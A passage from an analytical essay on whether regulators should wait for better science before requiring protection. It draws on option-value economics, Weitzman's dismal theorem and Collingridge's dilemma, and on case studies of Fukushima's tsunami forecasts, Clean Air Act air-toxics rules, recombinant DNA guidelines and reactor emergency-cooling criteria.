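This result depends heavily on the assumption that the remedy works. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it does nothing, and that the five-year study will also show whether it works. Protecting now still costs 20 but leaves half of the expected loss in place, for a total of 31.3. Waiting costs 23.6, because the regulator would buy the remedy later only if the hazard was severe and the remedy worked. Both totals omit losses after the fifth year, which are the same under either policy. Waiting is now the better choice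 unless the remedy has at least an 81% chance of working. The trade associations' complaint that blocking devices had barely been tested was therefore a stronger argument for delay than their complaint about the size of local peaks, at least where such a device was the only remedy.

Resale value strengthens the case for protecting now. If the company can recover half the cost of protection when the hazard turns out to be harmless, protecting now costs only 11 on average, and the break-even study length falls from 3.9 years to 1.8. This is one reason to start with portable generators, which can be resold, rather than floodwalls.

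### Does expecting to learn justify more caution now?

Both sides of these disputes expect better evidence, but some conclude that regulators should wait for it and others that regulators should avoid doing anything irreversible before it arrives. Economists have tried to find out whether the prospect of learning favors waiting or early precaution, compared with a world in which nobody expects to learn anything.

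Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compared decision makers who hold the same beliefs today but will learn different amounts before their next decision. If today's choice is all or nothing and final, the prospect of learning more can only weaken the case for committing, because information is useless to someone who has already committed. Similarly, a planner who can pave any share of a stretch of farmland should pave less now the more they expect to learn.

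But the result doesn't hold in every case. Epstein also considered a person who must decide how much to save before learning more about investment returns. This person has a reason to save more, so as to have money available when the information comes, and a reason to save less, because someone who expects to invest wisely later can worry less about the future. Which reason is stronger depends on how averse the person is to risk.

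Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found the same conflict in a model of pollution. People consume something that may turn out to be toxic, and the harm depends on how much has built up. If scientists will soon measure the toxicity, people can adjust their consumption later, which makes it safer to consume now. But how much they adjust will depend on the news, so their future is also more variable, and prudent people prepare for a variable future by holding back. In this model, expected learning justifies more caution now only if

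P > 2A, where A = −v″/v′ and P = −v‴/v″.

Here v is the benefit, or utility, people get from consumption, and the primes mark its derivatives. A measures risk aversion (how much people dislike a gamble), and P measures prudence (how much more they save when the future becomes riskier). Even this condition is enough only for certain families of utility functions, for small risks, or for risks with two possible outcomes.

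Economists often use a utility function with constant relative risk aversion γ. At consumption level c, A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition holds only when γ is below 1. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100. In a simulation with γ at 0.5, better information cut early consumption from 10 to 4. When people also couldn't remove the toxin faster than it decayed naturally, early consumption fell below 2. With γ at 2, better information raised early consumption in the reversible case. Adding irreversibility made the result ambiguous, because information and irreversibility then had opposite effects on early consumption.

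Later work has not settled how far the case for caution extends. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility favors keeping options open in more cases than economists had recognized, although the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. In *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich think the economic basis for a general precautionary rule is weak once other effects are considered. So neither slogan about future science is a reliable general rule. The argument for keeping options open is most secure for all-or-nothing choices, and few safety requirements are of that kind.

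These results are also limited to how the prospect of learning should change the level of caution, whereas regulators must decide what that level should be. Even if a society should relax slightly because it expects better science, it may still have excellent reasons to act now.

### When the worst case dominates

The worked example caps the loss at 1,000. For some hazards, nobody knows the maximum loss, and Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this uncertainty can overwhelm the rest of the calculation. An analyst calculates expected loss by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. If losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink, the total grows without limit as larger losses are included. This can happen when a distribution has fat tails, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes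 declines slowly.

Fat tails can come from limited data alone. Suppose outcomes follow a normal bell curve, which has thin tails, but researchers must estimate its width from a limited number of observations. They have to allow for the possibility that the true curve is wider than it looks, which fattens the tails. Under Weitzman's "dismal theorem," a society in this position would give up an unlimited amount today to have slightly more in the future, unless somebody sets a limit on how bad things can get. That limit is partly guesswork, and the answer depends heavily on it. In one illustration, with γ at 2 and a very high value placed on survival, people would give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life.

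The theorem's implication for learning matters more to a regulator considering whether to wait than the infinity does. Researchers can learn about ordinary outcomes from experience, but no finite record can establish how often the most extreme ones occur. If the worked example included a one-in-a-hundred chance that the loss would be 100,000 rather than 1,000, the break-even study length would fall from 3.9 years to 1.8. Researchers would be unlikely to confirm or rule out that chance in either period.

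William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. One is that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. A society with such preferences would pay that amount however small the chance of an impact, but real societies don't behave that way.

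The theorem also requires a very fat tail. In Nordhaus's simplified version, it applies only if γ is greater than 1 + k, where a larger k means a thinner tail. Nordhaus estimated k from the worst falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and most of his estimates were between 2 and 5. If k is 3, γ must exceed 4, which he considers higher than people's normal aversion to risk. His estimates are useful evidence about wars and commodity crashes, but weaker evidence about a hazard that has never occurred, the kind that worried Weitzman.

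Nordhaus suggests a practical check, using the example of a building code for an earthquake zone. Planners calculate that houses should stand 100 metres from a fault to survive a once-in-a-century earthquake, then repeat the calculation for rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the distance hardly changes, they can stop worrying about the rarest ones. If it keeps rising, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the rule depends mainly on how rare an earthquake they choose to plan for. Regulators could run the same check before settling on a design basis. Nordhaus adds that a terrible outcome justifies spending only if the spending can help prevent it.

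Weitzman (2009) had already answered an earlier version of these objections in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He pointed out that Nordhaus's own climate model uses the utility function Nordhaus was criticizing, so its moderate conclusions also depend on an uncertain assumption. In the published version of his critique, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) concluded that tail events need careful attention but that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. Nordhaus argues persuasively that a regulator shouldn't act on an infinite value produced by a formula. But analysts who leave out the worst cases may be ignoring most of the risk, and both economists warn against doing so casually.

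### Will the knowledge arrive?

Much of the theory of option value assumes that information arrives with time, whatever anyone decides. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". Some hazard science fits this assumption. Magnetic observatories keep recording, so ten years of waiting adds ten years of data about solar storms.

Some knowledge exists only if someone produces it. Engineers have to model or test transformers to learn which ones would overheat, and FERC pointed out that planners had little experience with the modelling tools while no rule required them to use any. However uncertain the hazard, waiting has no option value if nobody is studying it. Gollier and Treich (2020) warn in *Precautionary principle* that people may exploit missing evidence to promote their own interests.

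In the worked example, waiting for a two-year study costs 11.8. If nobody is responsible for the study and there is a one-in-three chance that it takes ten years, the average cost of waiting rises to 21.9, which is more than the cost of protecting at the start. Requiring somebody to do the study by a deadline may therefore be what makes it reasonable to defer protection.

People can learn about some hazards only by living with them. Doctors discover some side effects of a drug only after many patients have taken it, so a ban would stop the learning along with the harm. A study can also go out of date before it is finished if the hazard changes quickly, as it does with frontier AI.

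### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with many new technologies. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

In the worked example, mitigation costs 20 whether the company buys it now or later. Suppose instead that fitting it to a finished system costs 100. The two-year wait then costs 19.8, almost as much as protecting now. The study is as good as before, but its results are worth less because acting on them costs more.

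Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes show up quickly and cost little to reverse, rather than to regulate everything early. This advice applies to rules as much as to technologies. Companies that have paid to comply with a badly designed rule may defend it because it keeps out competitors who haven't. A rule is easier to correct if it has a review date or sets a goal without prescribing equipment.

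### The risks of precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because almost every course of action, including regulation, carries some risk. If a drug regulator demands more trials, it protects patients from side effects, but others die waiting for the drug. A country that closes its nuclear plants may burn more coal. A principle that forbids every risky step would forbid both approving the drug and delaying it, and both running the plants and closing them. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They pay particular attention to dangers that are easy to picture, and to losses rather than forgone benefits.

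To quantify his objection, suppose full mitigation has just over a 0.5% chance of itself causing a loss of 1,000. Protecting now then no longer has a lower expected loss than waiting for the five-year study. Weitzman raised a similar worry about his own theorem, asking how the worst risks of climate change compare with the worst risks of remedies such as geoengineering.

Defenders of precaution have answered the objection in several ways. The Rio wording rules out only one excuse for delay, so it doesn't forbid anything by itself. Daniel Steel answers the objection directly with a consistency test, which requires that a rule not also advise against the precaution it recommends. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would limit precaution to cases where probabilities are unreliable, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people would give up little they care about by avoiding it. Sunstein himself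 accepts a narrower principle against catastrophe, which allows special precautions when the worst outcomes are terrible and nobody can assign them probabilities.

These replies defend a more modest version of precaution. Its defenders must show that the protection they want is less dangerous than the hazard, which requires evidence about the protection itself. Sunstein's argument doesn't give general support to delay either, because waiting also carries risks.

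### What the answer turns on

Whether to wait is mostly a question of fact, although people may disagree about how much weight to give the worst cases. A regulator needs at least rough answers to these questions:

- When will the results arrive, and is anybody obliged to produce them?
- Could any plausible result change the decision?
- How likely is serious harm before then, and could people recover from it?
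- How much of the cost of protection is sunk, and how much more would it cost later?
- Does the remedy work, and what harm could it do?
- Is there a cheaper measure that would reduce the danger in the meantime?

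## What happened where protection waited for the analysis?

In 2008 the owner of the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant received an estimate that a tsunami could flood the site. It asked experts to review the science before it built any defenses, and a tsunami disabled the plant less than three years later. In the United States, a 1970 law required regulators to assess the health risk of each toxic air pollutant before limiting it, and over the next twenty years they limited only seven. Congress then changed the law to require controls first and the risk assessment afterward.

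### The tsunami forecasts at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built reactors 1 to 4 on ground 10 metres above sea level. When the government licensed the plant, engineers expected a tsunami of at most 3.1 metres, so they did not design the plant for a flooded site. The emergency power equipment stood on the ground floor or in the basement, where water could disable all of it at once.

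In July 2002 a government committee of earthquake researchers published a long-term assessment of the Japan Trench, where one tectonic plate slides beneath another off Japan's Pacific coast. According to the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022), the committee estimated about a 20% chance that a large tsunami-producing earthquake, with a magnitude of about 8.2, would strike somewhere along the trench within 30 years. The historical record included three such earthquakes since 1600, none of them off Fukushima. But the plates had a similar structure along the whole trench, so the committee concluded that the next one could happen anywhere along it.

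Other experts disagreed, some because they thought these earthquakes needed particular conditions on the seabed. Earlier in 2002, a Japan Society of Civil Engineers panel that included utility employees had published a method for calculating tsunami heights at nuclear plants that assumed no tsunami source off Fukushima. In 2003 the earthquake committee itself graded its confidence in both the location and the probability as C, or "slightly low," because it had little data.

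The nuclear regulator asked TEPCO about the assessment within weeks. TEPCO consulted one of its drafters, who had objected to its conclusion, and then told the regulator that it would handle such earthquakes through probability calculations. The regulator accepted this. In 2006, under new guidelines, the regulator told utilities to recheck their plants against even extremely rare tsunamis.

For that check, TEPCO had an affiliate apply a model of an 1896 earthquake to the trench off Fukushima and vary the assumptions using the civil engineers' method. In spring 2008 the affiliate reported that a wave could reach 15.7 metres above sea level at the southeast of the site, leaving water about 2.6 metres deep around reactor 4. On the east side, the wave would stay below the 10-metre ground level.

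TEPCO began to study defenses, then stopped. In July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of its nuclear division, decided to ask the civil engineers' society whether the tsunami estimate was appropriate, and his superior agreed in August. The chairman and the president heard in February 2009 that a wave of about 14 metres was possible. TEPCO kept the reactors running and did not report the estimate to the regulator until shortly before the accident.

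The wait may have looked like a small risk at the time. If such earthquakes arrive at a steady rate, a 20% chance in 30 years is about 2% over the 32 months from July 2008 to March 2011, and the chance of one directly off Fukushima was lower. But the same reasoning could justify each earlier delay, and over the period from the 2002 assessment to the accident, the chance comes to about 6%.

### What TEPCO could have built in time

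The earthquake of March 11, 2011, had a magnitude of 9.0 and ruptured about 450 km of the seabed, far more than the 2002 assessment had allowed for. Seawater covered almost the whole site, up to 5.5 metres deep around the main buildings, and disabled all the emergency power equipment serving reactors 1 to 4. Three of those reactors had been operating, and they overheated.

A seawall would have taken years to design and build, so an order in 2003 would probably have left enough time, but a decision in July 2008 might not have. Making the buildings and equipment rooms watertight would have been quicker. The Tokyo District Court found that TEPCO could have finished this in about two years, and that utilities had already made rooms watertight at other plants and in parts of Fukushima Dai-ichi, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction*. TEPCO shareholders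 also argued for an emergency power source on higher ground, the Taipei Times reported.

People still dispute whether any of this would have prevented the accident. Most of the Supreme Court justices who heard the residents' claims thought engineers would have designed a wall for the estimated wave. Such a wall would mainly have protected the southeast, but the actual tsunami also came in from the east. Justice Mamoru Miura, who dissented, pointed out that the estimate put water close to ground level on the east side. He thought a careful designer would have protected that side as well, because any such estimate is uncertain.

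Miura's argument about watertight doors is stronger. The water had entered through doors and other openings, while the walls and pillars held. Even without special protection, the buildings had kept some of it out. Justice Hiroyuki Kanno replied that before the accident no expert knowledge showed watertight doors to be a reliable defense against tsunamis. Still water 5.5 metres deep also presses on the foot of a door about twice as hard as water 2.6 metres deep, so doors designed for the estimate would have needed a generous safety margin. Nobody can now establish what margin TEPCO would have chosen.

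Justice Koichi Kusano thought that if the tsunami had been the smaller one that was predicted, the plant would probably have escaped a similar accident, but partly by luck. On the day of the earthquake, reactor 4 had no fuel in its core, and reactor 3 happened to be drawing outside power through reactor 2. Kusano was horrified by how much depended on chance and accepted that this could be a reason to find that the state had failed in its duty to act.

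### Was the science good enough to oblige anyone to act?

Japanese judges have given opposite answers from much the same evidence.

| Decision | Was the forecast enough to require protection? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fukushima District Court, 2017, on the state and TEPCO | Yes | Both liable |
| Supreme Court, June 2022, on the state | Majority did not decide | State not liable |
| Tokyo District Court, July 2022, on TEPCO executives | Yes | Four executives to pay ¥13.32 trillion |
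| Supreme Court, March 2025, criminal case against executives | No | Acquittals final |
| Tokyo High Court, June 2025, on the executives' civil liability | No | Award overturned |

The Fukushima court held that both the government and TEPCO could have used the 2002 assessment to foresee the danger. The Japan Times' *Government, Tepco ordered to pay ¥500 million in damages for Fukushima disaster* (2017) quotes the presiding judge calling the government's inaction "extremely unreasonable." The Sendai High Court agreed in 2020 that the minister should have ordered protection by the end of 2006. It also presumed that the measures residents proposed would have worked, provided they were reasonably specific, unless the state showed otherwise.

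The Supreme Court rejected that presumption in June 2022, by three votes to one. The majority called the 2008 estimate reasonable but did not rule on whether the minister had a duty to act on it. It found the state not liable because the residents had not shown that an order would have prevented the accident. Kanno voted with the majority but thought both TEPCO and the government had been "excessively slow" to check the assessment and consider defenses.

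The majority assessed what an order would have achieved by asking what TEPCO would probably have built under the practice of the time. Miura objected that the practice was undeveloped because regulators had gone more than 30 years without specific guidance on tsunamis. He argued that the majority's approach would let officials rely on ignorance that their own inaction had helped to create. FERC had made a similar point about planners' inexperience with storm-modelling software.

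A month later the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.32 trillion yen, which Fortune (2022) put at $97 billion. The court gave the assessment considerable weight because leading researchers had compiled it, and it held that a nuclear operator must guard against even a remote chance of a national catastrophe. It considered Muto's request for further study a "failure to take action."

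The Tokyo High Court overturned the award in June 2025. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the presiding judge said that TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that it was not enough to require the company to start construction quickly. The two courts seem to have disagreed more about how strong a warning must be before a company has to spend heavily on it than about seismology. The shareholders' lawyer said he would appeal to the Supreme Court, and no ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

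In the criminal case, the trial court doubted in 2019 that the assessment was objectively reliable, and the acquittals became final in March 2025 (CNIC, *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*). The legal scholar 前田 (*東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, 2025) considered that outcome predictable under existing Japanese case law on negligence. An acquittal is a weak guide to what a safety regulator should require, because criminal courts need much stronger proof to convict than regulators need to act.

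Later courts have followed the 2022 ruling on state liability. In January 2026 the Supreme Court made eight more high court judgments final, according to the Japanese science ministry's list, *前回審査会（第69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について* (2026). The Osaka District Court rejected state liability in September, according to Jiji Press's *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). The Sendai High Court also rejected it on October 16, in a case from the Tsushima district, where 98% of the land is still too contaminated for people to return. The residents plan to appeal, according to *故郷きれいにして返せ* (2026) in the Communist Party newspaper しんぶん赤旗.

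Fukushima is good evidence that a request for more study needs to come with an interim measure. If the civil engineers had endorsed the 15.7-metre estimate, a wall built to that height might still have failed, because the real earthquake was far larger than the one used in the estimate. Watertight rooms and power supplies on high ground would have depended less on an accurate tsunami estimate. The US orders requiring portable equipment after the accident were based on the same idea.

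Fukushima is weaker evidence about how often waiting is a mistake, because it is famous only because the tsunami came. A utility that postponed a seawall without incident would attract little attention. Immature science may not have been the main reason for the delay, either. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* notes that in 2012 a parliamentary commission blamed collusion between the government, regulators and TEPCO. Better seismology would not necessarily have fixed that.

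### Seven air pollutants in twenty years

Section 112 of the US Clean Air Act of 1970 covered air pollutants that could cause death or serious illness. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first had to list a pollutant as hazardous. It then had 180 days to propose emission limits and another 180 to make them final, unless it found that the pollutant clearly wasn't hazardous. The limits had to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety."

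These deadlines started only when the EPA listed a pollutant, and the agency had good reason to hesitate. For many substances that cause cancer, scientists could not identify a risk-free dose. Read literally, the law might then require zero emissions and close whole industries. The EPA could avoid that result by studying a pollutant longer before listing it.

By 1990 the EPA had listed eight pollutants and set limits for seven: asbestos, beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, benzene, arsenic and radionuclides. It had not finished a standard for the eighth, coke oven emissions. In *Taking Toxics Out of the Air* (2000), the agency estimated that these limits cut emissions by 125,000 tons a year.

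A federal appeals court eased the legal problem in 1987, when it held in a vinyl chloride case that "safe" need not mean free of risk. The EPA had to decide what was safe without considering cost, but it could consider cost when it chose the extra margin of safety. Two years later the agency applied this ruling to benzene. It treated a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person as the usual upper limit and aimed to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million. It still had to work through the pollutants one by one.

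### Controls first, risk review later

Congress rewrote section 112 in 1990 and put 189 pollutants on the list itself. Anyone who wanted a substance removed now had to show that there was enough evidence to consider it harmless. The new procedure has four main steps:

1. The EPA identifies industries with major sources, meaning plants that emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several combined.
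2. It finds out what the cleanest plants in each industry already achieve. Existing plants must match the average of the best-performing 12%, or of the best five if the industry has fewer than 30 plants. New plants must match the best-controlled similar plant. Cost can't weaken these minimum standards, but the EPA must consider it before going further.
3. Existing plants get up to three years to comply.
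4. Within eight years of setting a standard, the EPA carries out a residual risk review. It estimates the danger that remains and tightens the standard if public health still lacks an ample margin of safety.

Suppose an industry has 50 plants, and the best six emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 grams of a pollutant per tonne of product. Their average is 4, so existing plants may emit no more than 4 grams per tonne and new plants no more than 2. The EPA can calculate these limits without knowing how many cancers the pollutant causes. Eight years later, it might estimate that the most exposed neighbor has a lifetime cancer risk of 30 in a million. That is below the usual limit of 100 in a million, but the agency must still ask whether further cuts are worth their cost.

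The EPA finished the first round in 2004, about four years late, with 96 standards covering 174 types of industrial source. It expected them to cut emissions by about 1.7 million tons a year, nearly 14 times as much as the limits set before 1990. That difference is too large to dismiss, even though tons are a crude measure. A ton of one pollutant can be far more dangerous than a ton of another, and the early limits dealt with some of the most dangerous ones.

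For power plants, Congress still required the EPA to study the health risks first, and the agency could regulate only if it found this "appropriate and necessary." The study was due in 1993 and arrived in 1998. The EPA decided to regulate in 2000, reversed itself in 2005, and lost in court in 2008. Power plants had to comply with mercury limits from 2015, more than a decade after many other industries had installed controls. The power industry was also politically powerful, and its emissions were expensive to control, so the order of the steps may not explain the whole delay.

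### Did the technology rules cost too much?

Critics object that a rule based on available technology ignores how much harm it prevents, since a remote plant in the desert must install the same equipment as one beside a school. In *Reforming Environmental Law* (1985), the legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart argued that uniform technology requirements waste billions of dollars for this reason. The total risk from toxic air pollutants also looked modest. In 1990 the EPA estimated that they caused 1,700 to 2,700 cancer cases a year, out of roughly a million nationwide, and more than half of those cases were due to motor vehicles, which section 112 doesn't cover. That year the economist Paul Portney predicted in *Economics and the Clean Air Act* that the new air toxics program would cost $6 billion to $10 billion a year and yield at most $4 billion in benefits.

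The legal scholar Howard Latin had answered this kind of criticism in *Ideal versus Real Regulatory Efficiency* (1985), arguing that critics compare actual technology rules with an ideal system in which regulators know the harm from every plant. Regulators rarely have that information, and plants go on polluting while they collect it. The record of section 112 before 1990 supports him. Portney's cost forecast may also have been too high. In 1999 the EPA projected a cost of about $0.8 billion a year by 2010, in 1990 dollars, although this covered only the earlier standards. The agency put no dollar value on the health benefits of cutting toxic pollutants, so its study could not show that the program was worth its cost.

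The power plant rule was the critics' best example. The EPA expected it to cost $9.6 billion a year but could value the benefits of reducing mercury at only $4 million to $6 million. Nearly all the benefits it counted, at least $37 billion a year, came from removing fine soot with the same equipment. Defenders replied that the mercury figure covered only lost IQ among children in families that ate freshwater fish they had caught themselves. The EPA later concluded that it had overestimated the costs by billions of dollars. The mismatch can't be blamed on putting controls first, because for power plants the study came before the controls.

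The residual risk reviews were meant to correct standards that turned out too weak, but many were years late, and in 2017 federal courts set deadlines for dozens of overdue ones. In most cases the EPA found the remaining risk acceptable. Ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilize medical equipment, was an exception. The EPA set a standard for sterilizers in 1994 and left it unchanged after a review in 2006. In 2016 its scientists concluded that the gas was a far more potent carcinogen than they had thought, and in 2024 the agency ordered sterilizers to cut emissions by about 90%. In 2025 President Trump exempted dozens of sterilizers from the new limits for two years.

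A review scheduled for later can therefore catch what the first standard missed, if somebody makes the EPA do it. But it doesn't help companies when it finds that the risk was tiny all along. They have already installed the equipment, and the law doesn't let the EPA relax a minimum standard because the risk is low.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from postponing the risk assessment. In 1990 Congress also wrote the list itself, set deadlines and shifted the burden of proof, and any of these changes might have sped up the old procedure. The method also relied on some plants already having working controls. Regulators could copy the best 12% of plants without settling the toxicology, but they would have had nothing to copy in an industry that had not yet found any.

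## What happened where requirements came before the science?

In the 1970s, US agencies set safety requirements for genetic engineering, reactor cooling and truck brakes before researchers fully understood the hazard or the remedy. The genetic engineering rules turned out to be stricter than necessary, and the agency that wrote them began relaxing them within three years. The reactor rules were also too strict in most respects, but reactor owners waited 14 years for a rule that let them use realistic calculations. The truck rule may have made some trucks more dangerous, and in 1978 a court set aside its main provisions.

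### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 biologists reported a technique, known as recombinant DNA, for moving genes between species. They cut open a small loop of DNA from a bacterium, inserted DNA from another organism, and returned the loop to a bacterium, which copied the foreign DNA every time it divided. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Nobody knew whether a bacterium carrying genes from, say, a tumor virus could escape from a laboratory and make people ill.

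In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily postpone certain experiments until somebody had evaluated the danger or found a way to contain it. According to Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, about 150 people from 15 countries met the following February at the Asilomar conference center in California. They recommended that most experiments go ahead under containment, with protection strictest at first and changing as the risks became clearer.

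In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of US medical research, issued guidelines that bound every institution receiving its money for this work. The guidelines banned some experiments and gave each of the others two containment levels. The physical levels ran from P1 to P4. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, P2 added safety cabinets for some operations, P3 required air to flow into the laboratory rather than out of it, and P4 required scientists to work through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

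The biological levels specified which bacterium scientists could use. EK1 meant using K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2 and EK3, scientists had to weaken the strain further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight or dependent on a nutrient that is scarce in nature, and send data on its survival to NIH. A bacterium that dies outside the laboratory limits the harm from almost any gene, so nobody had to find out first which genes were dangerous. The NRC likewise did not have to identify each specific danger before ordering portable pumps after Fukushima.

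NIH issued the guidelines 11 weeks before it published its analysis of their environmental effects, the *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). Evidence on the hazard took longer. Experts at a June 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease.

NIH scientists then ran a test with polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in rodents and infects mice easily, so that a negative result would be informative. They put the virus's DNA into K-12, then gave mice the living bacteria by mouth or injection. The mice did not become infected.

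A companion study, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979), measured how infectious the DNA was without any bacterium. Injecting 0.0001 to 0.001 micrograms was typically enough to infect a mouse, although the bare DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less infectious than the whole virus. Mice that ate microgram quantities, roughly a thousand times as much or more, stayed healthy. This result was reassuring about a technician who accidentally swallowed some of an experiment, but less informative about other viruses or hosts hardier than K-12.

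NIH made its first large revision in December 1978, before these results appeared in print, so it relied partly on expert judgment. It lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted the safest ones. Under a new procedure, anyone could propose further changes, NIH would publish each proposal at least 30 days before an open meeting of its advisory committee, and the committee would vote. NIH then amended the guidelines about every three months. By 1983, Talbot wrote, scientists in thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones, and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard.

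The guidelines never became national law. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills in 1977, mostly to bring private companies under similar rules, but none reached the floor of either chamber. A few states and towns acted on their own. Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused the P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT while a citizens' board studied the question. Its members, who included a nurse and the owner of a heating oil business, knew nothing about the subject beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with a few additions.

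### Emergency cooling in reactors

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because its used fuel is radioactive. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps have to flood the core with new water within minutes. The fuel sits in thin tubes, called cladding, made of zircaloy, a zirconium alloy. Steam oxidizes hot zircaloy and makes it brittle, and a brittle tube may shatter when cold water reaches it. Fragments could then block the flow of water, and the core could melt.

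On June 29, 1971, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors before the NRC, issued interim criteria for emergency cooling. They took effect at once, according to a court opinion in the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), and the AEC opened a full inquiry five months later. Reactor makers, utilities, and a coalition of critics (about 60 groups and individuals) took part in 125 days of hearings, which produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The AEC's final rule, published in the Federal Register on January 4, 1974, lowered the highest permitted cladding temperature from 2,300°F to 2,200°F (1,204°C) and added a limit on oxidation.

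*The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) traces both limits mainly to tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Hobson, a researcher there, heated pieces of cladding in steam, plunged them into water, cut them into rings and squeezed the rings until they broke. Up to 2,200°F, he could predict a ring's brittleness from the thickness of the metal that had not turned into oxide or an oxygen-rich layer. Rings heated to 2,400°F were far more brittle than the thickness of the remaining metal suggested. At that temperature, this metal can dissolve enough oxygen, about 0.7% by weight, to become brittle too.

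The AEC could have relied on a more lenient test, in which researchers heated whole tubes and quenched them. Many of the tubes survived worse conditions than the new limits allowed. But a tube in a real reactor might also be pulled by its supports, pushed by neighboring tubes or shaken by an earthquake, and the commissioners did not believe that anyone could calculate all these forces. They required the cladding to stay ductile (able to bend without breaking) so that it could better withstand forces they had not foreseen. In the early 1980s, Japanese researchers clamped tubes in place before quenching them and found a much smaller safety margin than with unclamped tubes, although the AEC's limits were still adequate.

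To show that a plant met the limits, its owner had to simulate a pipe break on a computer. The simulation followed the heat stored in the fuel, the escape of the water, the heat from radioactive decay and the arrival of emergency water, and calculated the cladding's temperature throughout. Where the physics was uncertain, an annex to the rule called Appendix K told modelers which pessimistic assumption to make:

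- The reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power, with the hottest fuel at its highest permitted output.
- Radioactive decay produced 1.2 times as much heat as the draft industry standard predicted. Together with the extra 2% of power, this raised decay heat by about 22% (1.02 × 1.2 = 1.224).
- The escaping water carried away less heat than experiments suggested. The AEC thought this alone probably overstated the temperature of the fuel by several hundred degrees Fahrenheit.
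- Steam oxidized the cladding at the rate given by the Baker-Just equation, which tends to overestimate oxidation.

If the calculated peak cladding temperature was above 2,200°F, the owner had to change the equipment or run the reactor at lower power. The AEC did not know how hot the cladding would actually get, but it had good reason to think the peak would be lower than calculated. In a concluding statement that the NRC still publishes, the AEC's staff promised to propose changes as new information warranted.

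### What the cooling research changed

Years of experiments had shown by 1988 that real temperatures would be much lower than the Appendix K models calculated. The NRC therefore allowed a second method in a Federal Register notice (1988). An owner could use a realistic model if the owner estimated the model's uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. The NRC accepted 95% as high enough.

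Suppose an Appendix K model gives a peak temperature of 2,150°F for a plant, 50 degrees below the limit. A realistic model gives 1,500°F, with a standard deviation of 150 degrees. If the errors follow a bell curve, the owner can be 95% confident that the peak is below 1,500 + 1.645 × 150, or about 1,750°F. The plant now has about 450 degrees to spare and might be able to run at higher power. The NRC estimated that 5% more power would be worth $18 million to $127 million per plant over its remaining life.

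One commenter objected that the change was only about saving money and that large margins were fine. The NRC answered that the margins had served the public well in 1974, when uncertainty was great, but that keeping unnecessary ones used up resources that could improve safety elsewhere. The NRC again acted before knowledge was complete, with full-scale tests of one important effect unfinished and the methods for estimating uncertainty largely untried.

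The old margins had also made up for an error. Researchers found that a heat-transfer equation on the Appendix K list overstated cooling in some conditions. The NRC removed it from the list but let plants with approved models keep using it, because the models' other assumptions more than offset the error. If other changes to a model lowered the calculated peak temperature by 50 degrees or more, the owner had to stop using the equation in the conditions where it overstated cooling.

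Better knowledge was sometimes a reason to tighten the rule rather than relax it. The oxidation limit allowed steam to oxidize at most 17% of the cladding's thickness, but that number was right only if oxidation was calculated with the Baker-Just equation. Hache and Chung point out that a more accurate equation gives less oxidation for the same damaged tube, so the limit should have been lower too. The 1988 rule let owners use other equations but left the limit at 17%. An engineer who switched to a more accurate equation could therefore lose some of the safety margin without noticing.

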